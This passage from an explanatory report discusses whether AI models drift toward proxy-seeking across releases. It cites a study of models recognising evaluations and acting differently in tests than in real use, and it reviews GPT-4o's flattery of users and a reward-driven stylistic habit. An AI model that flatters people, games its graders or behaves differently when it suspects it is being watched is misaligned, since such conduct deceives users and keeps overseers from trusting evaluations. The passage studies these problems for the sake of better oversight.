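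A test can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI has said that its models recognize tests more with each generation, and that a test which seems realistic to one may look artificial to the next, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In a study published in November 2026, OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar real use of Codex. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

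The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the second case, ignoring the warning may have seemed like the right answer. Hsu and Arnesen did not assign these guesses at random, so some of the difference may come from the situations that prompted them. The result still suggests that reviewers can't correct a trend line by assuming that awareness of being tested always makes a model look better.

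The models in this study behaved very differently depending on what they thought the test was for. If that dependence grew from release to release, it would be much closer to proxy-seeking than a rise in test recognition alone would be, because recognising a test is partly a skill and a model could use it innocently.

### How far the public cases bear on proxy-seeking

In all three cases, somebody noticed a warning sign while there was still time to investigate. A researcher asked about goblins, testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, and Anthropic's audits found remarks about testing. Better detection would have helped in some places, but the developers also had no firm rule for handling a change that was real, unexplained and apparently minor. If drift were slow, reviewers would face this kind of change at every release.

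These cases were probably easier to detect than slow proxy-seeking would be. Millions of people could see the goblins and the flattery, and the models often wrote down their suspicions about tests. A model that had become slightly better at satisfying its graders might give users nothing to complain about. Public cases are also a biased sample, since developers can explain only the changes that somebody noticed.

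None of these three cases shows a slow rise in proxy-seeking across releases. The goblin habit built up over several releases, but it was a habit of style. GPT-4o's pursuit of approval was proxy-seeking, at least in its behaviour, but it arrived in one update. Evaluation awareness has changed unevenly, and it is an ability that a proxy-seeking model could use, not proxy-seeking itself. The goblin case does show that a faulty reward can affect several releases in a row, even after the developer has measured its first effects.
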